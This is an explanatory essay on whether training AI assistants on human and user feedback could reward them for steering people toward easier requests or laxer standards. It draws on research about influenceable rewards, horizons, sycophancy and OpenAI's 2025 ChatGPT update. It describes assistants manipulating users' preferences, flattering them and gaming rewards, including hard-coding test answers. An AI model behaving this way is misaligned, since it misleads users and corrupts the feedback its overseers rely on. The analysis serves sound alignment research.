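# Could training on user feedback lead AI assistants to steer people toward conversations that are easier to satisfy?

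## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies train in two broad phases. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Post-training then teaches it to answer requests, and much of this phase trains it to score well on people's judgements of which replies are good. An assistant can score higher by giving better replies. It can also score higher if the people judging it start to ask for easier things, expect less or approve more readily. Steering means causing these changes in users, and the question is whether current training methods reward it.

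Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants to know why missed appointments rose last winter and uploads eight inconsistent spreadsheets. One assistant attempts the analysis. It takes several rounds, makes a mistake merging the data and reaches only a partial answer, and the manager gives it a middling rating. Another assistant replies that records this messy rarely support a firm conclusion, and offers to write a list of common reasons patients miss appointments and a reminder letter. The manager accepts, gets a polished result within seconds and gives it a thumbs-up. A month later, the manager starts by asking for a letter and doesn't ask about the spreadsheets.

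The second assistant may have given sound advice. Some data is too messy, and a good human analyst would sometimes have replied the same way. But the thumbs-up would look the same if the analysis had been feasible.

### How assistants learn from human judgements

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI post-trains its models. The company first fine-tunes a model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a weighted set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

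Some of those signals come from people, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, but people can compare two replies and pick one. Records of these choices are called preference data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how companies collect them. A paid annotator, following detailed instructions, compares two replies to the same prompt and marks which is better and by how much. Training commonly uses only which reply was better and discards by how much. The chosen reply may still be incorrect, because the annotator only has to judge it better than the other one.

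Human judgement is too slow to score every reply during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the preference data. It assigns each reply a number. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the gap between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a person prefers one reply to the other: a gap of zero means 50%, a gap of one about 73%. The developers then adjust the assistant to earn high numbers. At this stage engineers speak of the assistant as a policy, meaning a rule that picks a reply for each situation, and the usual objective is

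expected reward − β × (distance from the reference model),

where the reference model is the assistant as it stood before this stage and β sets how heavily the objective penalises drift away from it.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert describes the typical failure, over-optimisation, in which training keeps pushing the score up while the replies get better for a while and then worse. Fresh data helps, and companies may repeat the loop many times. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated both the reward model and the policy roughly every week with new human judgements.

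User feedback differs from annotators' ratings because it comes from people using the product for their own purposes. An annotator compares two replies against written guidelines, while a user usually sees one reply, has no guidelines, and may not react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list thumbs up and down, the tone of the next message, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether the user returns the next day. They trained on a heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, and the hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the chatbot.

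An assistant has far more scope to steer users than annotators because users set their own tasks. They choose what to ask, judge the answers, and return with new requests after months of experience with the same assistant, while an annotator's guidelines stay the same whatever the assistant replies.

Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the reactions that people express inside conversations, such as "great job" or a rephrased request, and found them noisy. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for not refusing an improper request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the noise comes largely from how researchers have measured the benefit. They had a larger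 and a smaller model revise flawed replies with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of these real conversations, but agreed well on a companion set of deliberately planted errors, where complaints also helped. The experiment tested written complaints and single revisions, and a thumbs-up carries much less information. Still, companies have good reason to want this data, because users know things about their own problems that neither annotators nor AI judges can see.

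### The claim

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike raised this worry before ChatGPT, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They first considered a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. They regarded the second method as a form of cheating in cases such as news recommendation, because the system changes the task instead of solving it. They then extended the point to any system that learns from human feedback, which could "alter human preferences, making them easier to satisfy" as a way to improve. Their experiments used small simulated environments and did not include assistants.

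Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, apply the argument to AI assistants and credit an earlier version to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her does. So it soothes her, and she ends up content with a diet she had wanted to give up.

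Neither version requires an assistant that plans to manipulate anyone. Reinforcement learning makes behavior more likely when high scores follow it. If high scores tend to follow replies that lower people's ambitions, and the training method credits those replies for the scores, such replies become more common, even if nothing in the model represents the user's ambitions.

### Better answers or easier questions

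A little arithmetic shows why the problem would be hard to notice. Sort requests into kinds, and let pₖ be the share of requests that are of kind k and rₖ the average satisfaction with replies to that kind. Average satisfaction is then

J = Σ pₖ rₖ.

When J changes between two dates, the change splits exactly into two sums:

ΔJ = Σ pₖ(old) Δrₖ + Σ Δpₖ rₖ(new).

The first sum is the quality effect, the gain from better-rated replies to the old mix of requests. The second is the composition effect, the gain from a change in the mix.

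Suppose half of users' requests are hard and half are easy, and users are satisfied at a rate of 0.5 on the hard ones and 0.9 on the easy ones. Average satisfaction is then 0.70. The table shows three ways it could rise.

| | Share of hard requests | Satisfaction, hard | Satisfaction, easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Better replies, same mix | 50% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
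| Same replies, easier mix | 25% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Worse replies, easier mix | 25% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

A company that tracks only average satisfaction sees the same ten-point gain in the second and third rows, though no reply has improved in the third. In the last row, the average rises even though satisfaction with every kind of request has fallen.

When quality and mix change together, the split between their effects is partly a matter of convention. Suppose satisfaction with hard requests rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while their share falls to 25%. Average satisfaction rises by 0.15. Under the formula above, 0.10 of that is due to quality and 0.05 to composition. Weighting quality by the new mix and composition by the old rates would instead give 0.05 for quality and 0.10 for composition. Anyone reporting such a split should therefore state the weights.

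The example depends on some requests being easier to satisfy than others, and there is decent evidence that they are. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, examined conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024, including about 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chatbot did best at writing, explaining and communicating, and worse at data analysis and image generation, both by users' ratings and by an automatic estimate of whether it had completed the task. The difficulty of a task seems to matter less. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, estimated that Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that call for a college degree and 70% of those that call for less than a high-school education. With a gap of only four points, an assistant would gain little by steering people toward tasks that require less education. It could gain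 more by steering them toward a different kind of activity, such as warm personal conversation, which the hearts in Meta's data suggest is among the best rated.

ChatGPT's history shows why a rise in average satisfaction is hard to interpret. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, automatically classified a large sample of its conversations. According to PPC Land's trade-press report on the study, *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by three to one in late 2024 and by four to one in July 2025, a rise from 75% to 80% of the interactions that were clearly one or the other. Over much the same period, requests for information or advice, which users rate more highly, grew faster than requests to carry out a task. Technical help, where satisfaction is lower according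 to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, shrank from nearly 12% of messages to about 5%. If technical requests went well 30 percentage points less often than the requests that replaced them, which is a generous guess, the decline in technical help would explain about two of the five points. Better models probably explain a good part of the rest.

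A composition effect could count as steering only to the extent that the assistant's replies cause the shift in the mix of conversations. The mix also changes when new people sign up, the company adds a feature, or the school term ends. Users also learn for themselves what works, and Anthropic notes that people bring Claude the tasks they are more confident it can do.

The formula also can't distinguish a better reply from a user who has come to rate the same reply more highly, because rₖ rises in both cases. If the clinic manager gave vague answers 0.5 in January and gives equally vague ones 0.6 in December, the company's figures show a better assistant. Krueger and colleagues separate the two kinds of change in standard statistical terms. A shift in P(x) is a change in who uses the assistant and what they bring to it, which includes driving away people who are hard to please. A shift in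 P(y|x) is a change in how a given person responds to a given thing. Carroll and colleagues include the second kind in their mathematics by letting every evaluation depend on the person's state of mind at the time, which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Detecting it in practice would require showing users the same reply on two different dates.

### Steering, sycophancy and persuasion

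Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice, is the better-known fault of assistants that learn from approval. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes a severe case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and withdrew it within days. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and it concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar tendency in annotators' choices. In its statistical analysis of 23 features of paired replies, agreement with the user's existing beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though the data also rewarded truthfulness.

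A sycophantic reply fits the user's present opinions and is rewarded at once, whereas steering changes the user, and most of its reward comes later, when the user brings easier requests or applies looser standards. The assistant that turned down the spreadsheets might well have passed a test for sycophancy, because it did not flatter the manager and it disagreed with the manager about what the data could support. Anthropic's test, described in a 2026 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, checks whether Claude is willing to push back, hold a position under challenge, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly. By that standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, rising to 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These figures are useful, but every criterion applies to the current conversation, so the test does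 not measure changes in what the user asks for later.

The two faults can reinforce each other. Someone who has been praised for a year may lose patience with criticism, and then flattery has become steering. OpenAI's account describes a clear case of sycophancy in the model's replies, but it contains no evidence that users' standards changed, so it doesn't show steering.

Persuasion is a much wider category than steering. An assistant that explains why a diet is dangerous, or why a proof strategy cannot work, changes what the user wants, and people often consult it for that purpose. Krueger and colleagues want training not to reward changing people's preferences, which is different from rewarding an assistant for keeping them fixed, and they see nothing wrong with changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Steering changes people in a particular direction, towards being easier to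 satisfy. An assistant that teaches students to demand sources has persuaded them but not steered them, because it has made its own job harder. Steering also doesn't require persuasion, since people will learn to stop bringing hard requests to an assistant that handles them poorly.

### What has to be true

The claim depends on a series of conditions, and it fails if any one of them does. Krueger and colleagues offer useful terms for these conditions. An incentive is present when some behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden when the learning method works as if the incentive were not there, and revealed when the method can detect it, though the system may still not pursue it.

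The claim first assumes that an assistant's replies affect what users later ask or how they later judge its answers. This depends on how people react, and the effect could easily go the other way. The clinic manager might have taken the spreadsheets to a competitor, or come back annoyed and harder to please.

Training must also give the earlier reply credit for the later approval, which doesn't happen automatically. Lambert notes that in ordinary preference data, the annotator normally judges only the reply to the last prompt in a conversation, so the comparison contains no information about what a user might ask a month later. The earlier reply could still get credit in other ways. Some training methods add up rewards over a whole conversation. Companies also choose among finished versions of a model. Before a release, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns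 among a small group of users, and these data would include any change in those users during the trial.

The claim also assumes that training can produce this strategy. Hearts on one message in a thousand provide little information, the benefit comes late, and users change for many reasons unrelated to the assistant. But the strategy doesn't have to be elaborate. A slight tendency to propose the smaller task, repeated across millions of conversations, would be enough, and training can produce that without a theory of any particular user.

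Finally, the claim assumes that other pressures don't outweigh the gain from steering. Han and colleagues trained on their emoji signal alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a helpfulness reward that penalizes evasive replies would discourage steering. The gain also shrinks as the assistant gets better at hard requests, so it is largest where assistants still do badly and users can tell. In the two-kind example, hard requests satisfy users at a rate of 0.5 and easy ones at 0.9, so moving a tenth of all requests from hard to easy raises the average by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04. If the assistant improves until the rate for hard requests is 0.85, the same shift raises the average by only 0.005.

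## When does training reward changing the user?

Much post-training gives a reply no credit at all for its effect on later requests. Developers assemble a set of prompts before training starts, and each update depends only on how well the model's answers to those prompts score. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write down what this procedure maximises. Apart from the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, it is

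J = E[r(x, y)], where x comes from D and y from π(· | x).

Here D is the fixed set of prompts, x is one of them, y is the reply that the policy π produces, and r is the reply's score. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the same objective, written as a plain average over N fixed prompts.

In this formula, a reply can't affect the next x. The set D fixes every share pₖ in the earlier breakdown of average satisfaction, so the model can score higher only by raising the ratings rₖ. A reply that discouraged the clinic manager from ever bringing a spreadsheet again would get no extra reward for that, because the next prompt comes from the same list regardless. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, a problem in which each choice brings a reward but doesn't affect which situation comes next. The name comes from the example of a gambler at a row of slot machines.

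This objection refutes the simplest version of the claim. It is strongest for training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and there is no user to influence. Clay and colleagues restricted their analysis to that setting because conversation is harder to analyse. They note that when a model talks with a person, what comes next depends on how the person responds.

### When the next message depends on the last reply

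Now suppose that training adds up the scores over a conversation of H turns:

J_H = E[r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(x_H, y_H)].

Only the first request, x₁, comes from the fixed set. The user writes x₂ after reading the reply y₁, so y₁ gets credit for the second score as well as its own, including any part of the second score that is due to x₂ being an easier request. The horizon H is the number of steps of reward that count toward a reply.

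Say the clinic manager asks about the missed appointments. If the assistant attempts the analysis, its reply earns 0.5, and the manager asks another hard question, for which the reply also earns 0.5. If the assistant proposes a reminder letter instead, the manager is disappointed and the reply earns only 0.3, but the manager then asks for the letter, which earns 0.9.

| First reply | Score now | Score next turn | Total, horizon 1 | Total, horizon 2 |
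|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the analysis | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Propose the letter | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Training favours the attempt if the horizon is one turn but the letter if it is two, even though the longer horizon doesn't make the assistant better at anything.

Modest changes to the numbers reverse this result. Many training methods multiply the next turn's reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The letter then earns more total reward only if 0.3 + 0.9γ exceeds 0.5 + 0.5γ, which requires γ above 0.5. Even without discounting, if the manager sometimes ignores the suggestion and returns to the spreadsheets, the letter earns more only if the manager follows the suggestion more than half the time. If some managers who get the letter leave for a competitor and earn the assistant nothing more, the letter loses its advantage once about 22% of them leave. Attempting the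 analysis would also earn more if the assistant could get more than 0.6 on each hard request.

A harder problem is that good behaviour can earn exactly the same scores as steering. An assistant might respond to the spreadsheets by asking which of the eight the manager trusts. The manager finds the question tiresome and rates it 0.3, but answers it and rates the resulting analysis 0.9. A horizon of one turn penalises this question just as it penalises the letter. Developers extend the horizon largely to encourage such questions, since assistants tend to guess at details that users leave out. Shortening it again to prevent steering would discourage some of these questions too, and developers can't tell from the scores alone whether an assistant is steering users or asking useful questions.

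### Users whose standards change

In the clinic example, only the requests change, and the manager keeps judging replies by the same standard. Carroll and colleagues built a framework in which the standard can change too. It extends the usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. In their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the reward function depends on θ, which represents the person's current state of mind. Each action can change both the world and θ, and the same step can receive a higher reward under one θ than under another.

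Someone designing a training objective therefore has to choose whose judgement counts. Three possible choices are

real-time reward: Σ R_θt(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

final reward: Σ R_θH(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

initial reward: Σ R_θ0(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s is the state of the world, a is the action and each sum runs over all H steps. Real-time reward scores each step by the person's view at that moment. Final reward scores the whole history by the view the person ends up with, and initial reward by the view the person started with.

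Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can expose him to them or do nothing. Bob rates exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and as a believer he rates it at +100. A step without exposure returns him to his earlier views. Counting inaction as 0, a system that exposes Bob at every step earns the following totals:

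| Whose judgement counts | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment (real-time) | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end (final) | +100 | +200 | +300 |
| Bob's at the start (initial) | −100 | −200 | −300 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob yields a net gain from the third step. Under final reward it does so at once, because his original objection never counts. Initial reward doesn't favour converting him, but only because he started as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the best policy would be to keep him one and pull him back whenever he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a client's preferences at the outset and then train the chatbot on those preferences. If the client starts by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot has an incentive to encourage them, even if the client would otherwise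 have come to question them.

A company that totals thumbs-up ratings counts each one regardless of the user's state of mind, so it adds Bob's ratings as a sceptic to his ratings as a believer. One can object that this sum makes no sense, since the two sets of ratings may not be on a common scale, and Carroll and colleagues agree that the comparison is contested.

To say that a system influenced someone, one needs to know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the system with an inaction policy, which never does anything. A policy π influences the user if

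P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction),

that is, if the probabilities of the user's successive states of mind differ from what they would have been under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the user in this sense. The definition doesn't involve intentions, and it includes side effects.

Influence in this sense, like persuasion, is much broader than steering, and it includes teaching that makes students harder to please. It is also unclear what would count as inaction for a chatbot. Even an assistant that returned a blank page would change the clinic manager's views, including the manager's view of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction baseline is hard to define in practice, but defend it as a tool for theoretical analysis.

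Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward is certain to create an influence incentive. It covers users with just two possible states of mind: θ_A at the start, and θ_B once the system has taken a particular influencing action. Let r̄ stand for the average real-time reward per step over an endless interaction, and s_B for the situation just after that action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε

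r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where π′ ranges over every policy that never causes the change. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximise real-time reward influence the user. Bringing the change about costs a fixed amount, while the advantage afterwards grows by at least ε with every step, so it eventually covers any cost.

Suppose the clinic manager would keep rating careful partial analyses at 0.5, but after one discouraging talk about messy data would rate any tidy summary at 0.9 from then on. Each later turn would then earn the assistant 0.4 more. If the talk itself earns 0.3 instead of 0.5, the next turn's gain more than makes up for the 0.2 lost.

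The theorem applies only when the outcome of every action is certain and the user can never return to θ_A. Real people have more than two states of mind, respond unpredictably and recover their standards, often as soon as a colleague shows them something better. The theorem doesn't cover even Bob, because he reverts when the exposure stops. His case shows that influencing the user can increase reward without these conditions, but each such case has to be calculated separately.

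The theorem also compares changing the user with the best policy that leaves the user alone, so an assistant that could score 0.9 by doing the hard analysis well would have no such reason to give the talk. The theorem applies equally to a manager who has learned to keep cleaner records and is happier because the analyses have improved. It shows that changing users can increase reward, but not that the change is bad.

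### Longer and shorter horizons

Researchers had reached opposite conclusions about how far ahead a system should optimize, which is called its horizon. Krueger and colleagues, among others, recommended short horizons so that a system could not gain from changing people. A 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender system suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues show how both can be right, because the horizon affects a system's influence on users in three ways.

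The training horizon limits which plans a system can carry out. If winning someone over to an idea takes ten exchanges, the system can't finish within a five-exchange horizon, so training can't reward the plan. The horizon also determines whether influence yields a net gain in reward. The system can convert Bob in one step, for example, but there is no net gain until the third. For both reasons, a shorter horizon makes training less likely to reward changing the user.

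The third effect is that a long horizon can make training account for the later harms of influence. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement today but leaves the reader disillusioned and less interested in what the system recommends tomorrow. Suppose, for illustration, that clickbait gets a reward of 1.0 now and 0.1 at the next step, while an honest headline gets 0.6 at each. Clickbait gets more reward over one step (1.0 versus 0.6) but less over two (1.1 versus 1.2). Similarly, an assistant could present a faulty analysis to a manager as finished. The manager would be delighted until they noticed that the figures didn't add up, and training would penalise the reply only if it counted their later complaint.

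As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can start to increase total reward and then stop doing so. In one of Carroll and colleagues' worked examples, a system that leaves the user alone receives a reward of 1 at every step. One that influences the user receives −10 twice, then 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence yields more total reward at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and less at all others. When several kinds of influence are possible, a change of horizon that removes the incentive for one may create an incentive for another. For example, a recommender with a longer horizon might give up clickbait but start forming habits in users. Carroll and colleagues offer that case as a hypothetical, but it is enough to show that no horizon is safe in general.

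Carroll and colleagues classify ordinary RLHF in two ways, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is a single token (a word or piece of a word), the annotator forms an opinion while reading and gives a verdict at the end. This resembles final reward, and it favours whatever has won the reader over by the last line, including flattery, an air of authority or silence about a difficulty. They concede that this stretches the notion of a changing preference, and it also requires that annotators' judgement of each reply be unaffected by the replies they read before. If a step is a whole reply, developers usually train only for the score of the next reply, which is myopic reward with a horizon of one.

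Both readings can be correct, and together they show how far the objection about fixed prompts applies. Ordinary RLHF can reward a reply for winning over its reader, but not for the easier requests that may follow. This distinction matters little in practice when the reader is an annotator, who moves on to somebody else's prompt. But a user who has just given a thumbs-up will write the next request in the state of mind that the reply produced. Training doesn't reward the reply for its effect on that next request, though selection among successive versions of a model might.

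### Training on whole conversations

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues described a variant of RLHF in which users rate every reply during normal use and training maximises the sum of those ratings. They considered this close to real-time reward but didn't know of anyone who commonly did it. Researchers have since built several similar methods, mostly with simulated users.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, come closest. They fine-tuned a language model on about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations to play the user. Before writing each message, the simulated user privately notes its reaction to the assistant's last reply and rates the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a small assistant to maximise its average rating over the conversation.

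Averaging removes any reward for prolonging the conversation, but the incentive from the clinic example remains, because attempting the analysis averages 0.5 per turn and proposing the letter averages 0.6. A sample conversation in the paper shows how ratings can depend on the user's current request. The user wants a browser extension that connects to a web application, and the first two replies get a 2 and a 1. The user then pastes in an error message, and an explanation of it gets a 5, although there is still no working extension. People normally solve programming problems by narrowing them down, but an assistant could also get that 5 by leading the user to settle for the narrower problem.

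Other features of the method work against steering. The simulator's instructions describe the user's goal, which stays the same throughout, so a simulated clinic manager always has a reason to return to the missed appointments. Nothing carries over to the next conversation, which rules out the slow changes in users that would matter most in a product. The training also clearly improved the assistant, which met 41% of the requirements on a benchmark of 1,024 fixed tasks, up from 29%. Because the tasks did not change, an easier mix of requests can't explain that gain, but the benchmark also could not have detected steering.

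Whether training rewards changing the user also depends on who assigns the score. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also trained an assistant on simulated conversations, but according to Naous and colleagues they had a separate judge model score each conversation as a whole. Lowering the simulated user's standards doesn't raise the score if the judge's standards stay the same. Getting the user to ask for something easier could still raise it, unless the judge scores the assistant against the original request. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses what it calls task rewards. It samples a group of complete conversations for each task and reinforces replies from those that score above the group's average. If the score measures completion of the task set at the start, talking the user out of that task lowers the assistant's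 score. This looks like an easy safeguard when the task is known in advance, but real users often work out what they want as they go.

Naous and colleagues found that replacing the outside judge with the simulated user's own ratings cut the computation needed for training by more than half, with slightly better results. This gives developers a reason to train on the user's own ratings, even though an assistant trained that way could earn more reward by changing the user's standards.

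Some methods give credit for later turns explicitly. *YIELD* (2026) presents a dataset of 2,281 interviews and similar dialogues for training systems that draw information out of people. It credits each of the interviewer's utterances with

Σ γᵏ Rₜ₊ₖ₊₁,

the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow, where each reward reflects how informative the respondent's answer was. The stated purpose is to take account of an utterance's effect on the entire remaining dialogue. An interviewer needs this, because an early question that merely puts a witness at ease may produce the best answer an hour later. Changing the other person's state of mind is part of the job.

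The reward can also come from the user's next message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an AI agent while people use it. After each reply, a judge model reads what the user writes next and casts several votes of +1, −1 or 0, and the majority vote becomes the reply's score. Thanking the agent counts in the reply's favour, while asking the same thing again counts against it. If the user corrects the agent, for example by complaining that it should have checked a file first, the system also turns the correction into a hint about what the reply should have been.

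Here the user's reaction is the reward, so the agent can gain reward by influencing that reaction, even without a long horizon. The agent receives +1 if a manager accepts the letter and thanks it, but −1 if the manager protests and asks for the analysis again, probably with a hint that pushes the agent back towards the task. The method therefore discourages redirection that users resist but can reward redirection that they accept. Wang and colleagues tested the personal agents on simulated users from various professions and found that the agents adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions. They did not examine whether the users' requests changed.

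Some systems learn from the user's next message without training the assistant's replies. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) computes a score from keywords that express sentiment in the user's next turn. It uses this score to adjust a numerical profile of the user, which determines which stored memories the assistant consults. Such a system could still learn to bring up whatever pleases the user, but it has far less scope to do so than one that trains the assistant's replies.

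Training may not produce a behaviour even when it would be rewarded, because it can't reinforce what a model never tries. Clay and colleagues gave models a reward only when they produced one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time eventually learned to do so reliably, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. They also point out that a long conversation can involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to work out which choices led to a late reward. Both points count against elaborate campaigns of manipulation, but much less against a slight tendency to propose the smaller task, because a model can easily produce it by chance and the easier request may arrive in the next message.

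### Rewarding an accurate picture of the user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, added a reward for learning about the user. In one of their settings, a language model teaches simulated students, some of whom prefer hands-on activities and others stories. Ordinary multi-turn RLHF scores the teacher only at the end of the conversation, which gives little information about which early questions were useful. Wan and colleagues therefore had a second model estimate the student's preference after each turn and rewarded the teacher when the estimate improved.

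Such a score could rise because the teacher has understood the student, or because the student has become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues had the same worry about recommender systems that predict clicks. Whether it applies here depends on how one measures the improvement, and Wan and colleagues tried several measures. With b(u) as the estimated probability that the student is of type u, u* as the true type and |U| as the number of types, two of them are

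accuracy: φ = b(u*) − 1/|U|

certainty: φ = Σ b(u) log b(u) + log |U|.

Suppose the estimate starts at 50% for each type and moves to 90% for stories. If the student prefers stories, accuracy rises from 0 to 0.4 and certainty from 0 to about 0.37. If the student prefers hands-on activities, accuracy falls to −0.4, but certainty still rises to 0.37. A teacher rewarded for certainty can therefore gain by pressing every student to talk as if they prefer stories. Wan and colleagues observed what they call "controlling behavior" in models trained with the certainty reward. The users were simulated and the effect occurred within single conversations, but it is a direct example of a reward for understanding people that also encouraged models to steer them.

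The way the reward accumulates matters as well. Wan and colleagues' preferred form pays γφ(new) − φ(old) at each turn, where γ is the discount factor. When one adds these payments up over T turns, everything cancels except

γᵀφ(final) − φ(first).

In an endless conversation, the first term shrinks to zero, so the bonus is the same whatever the teacher does. It can speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. In a conversation that ends, a little of that term remains, which slightly rewards the teacher for finishing with a student who is easy to classify. Rewarding accuracy itself at every turn encourages longer conversations. A teacher that is 90% sure of the right type gets another 0.4 in reward for each further turn, and models trained this way did prolong their conversations.

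Rewarding accuracy is safer than rewarding certainty as long as the student's true type is known and fixed. In these experiments it was both, because the researchers assigned it. Real students have no assigned type, so a company would have to infer one from their later choices, such as whether they pick the lesson with a story in it. The accuracy reward could then be open to the same manipulation as the certainty reward, because a teacher that offered stories until a student always chose them would end up with an accurate model of that student.

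## Can training that looks only one step ahead reward it too?

Training that scores each reply only on its own turn gives it no credit for later requests, so it should not reward steering. Krueger and colleagues tested whether such training does ignore the future. They built small simulated tasks in which a learner could do worse now to make its later tasks easier, and they set each learner to count only its present score. Ordinary learners almost never did this, but many did when the researchers added a procedure that repeatedly copied the best-scoring learners.

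### From an incentive to a behaviour

Training won't necessarily make a system change its users, even if changing them would raise its score. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive can be present without being revealed to the learner, and revealed without being pursued. They count an incentive as revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance would explain.

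Suppose a news recommender earns points for predicting clicks, and moderate readers are harder to predict than partisans. This creates an incentive to drive moderates away. An algorithm that learns only from whether each prediction was right can't detect that incentive, because losing a reader affects which predictions come later but not the current score. A procedure that compares several recommenders after a month can detect it, since those with fewer moderates left will tend to have better records. Even then, the recommender may never drive anyone away, because working out which articles put moderates off may be too hard, or getting better at prediction may earn more points.

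Carroll and colleagues' theorem covers only whether the incentive is present, so we can infer little from it about what a given training method will produce. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because lack of capacity, lack of training or chance can keep a learner from pursuing a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tasks so simple that they would expect any learner able to detect the incentive to act on it. They call these tasks unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

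The AI researcher Alex Turner objects to the stronger inference that a model trained on reward comes to want reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that this computation need not be about reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to go again, mostly because the evening reinforced thoughts about friends and pizza. Evolution selected for spreading genes but did not produce creatures that aim to do so. Turner adds that the theorems guaranteeing maximum reward depend on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as the learner trying every action.

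If Turner is right, training an assistant on thumbs-up ratings doesn't imply that it has satisfaction as its goal, or that it will search for new ways to get it that never came up in training. But training can still reinforce steering as a habit, without the assistant having it as a goal. Turner separates the pursuit of reward from cases in which a model finds an unintended way to score, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem, and he agrees that current models often do this. Krueger and colleagues' tests show that a goal isn't needed even in much simpler learners, one made of two adjustable numbers and another of a single number. Both can end up giving up present reward for an easier future, though neither can hold a goal in any ordinary sense.

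### A bad guess and a prisoner's dilemma

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers at every step, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers are random and average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, and guessing zero for it will then produce no error.

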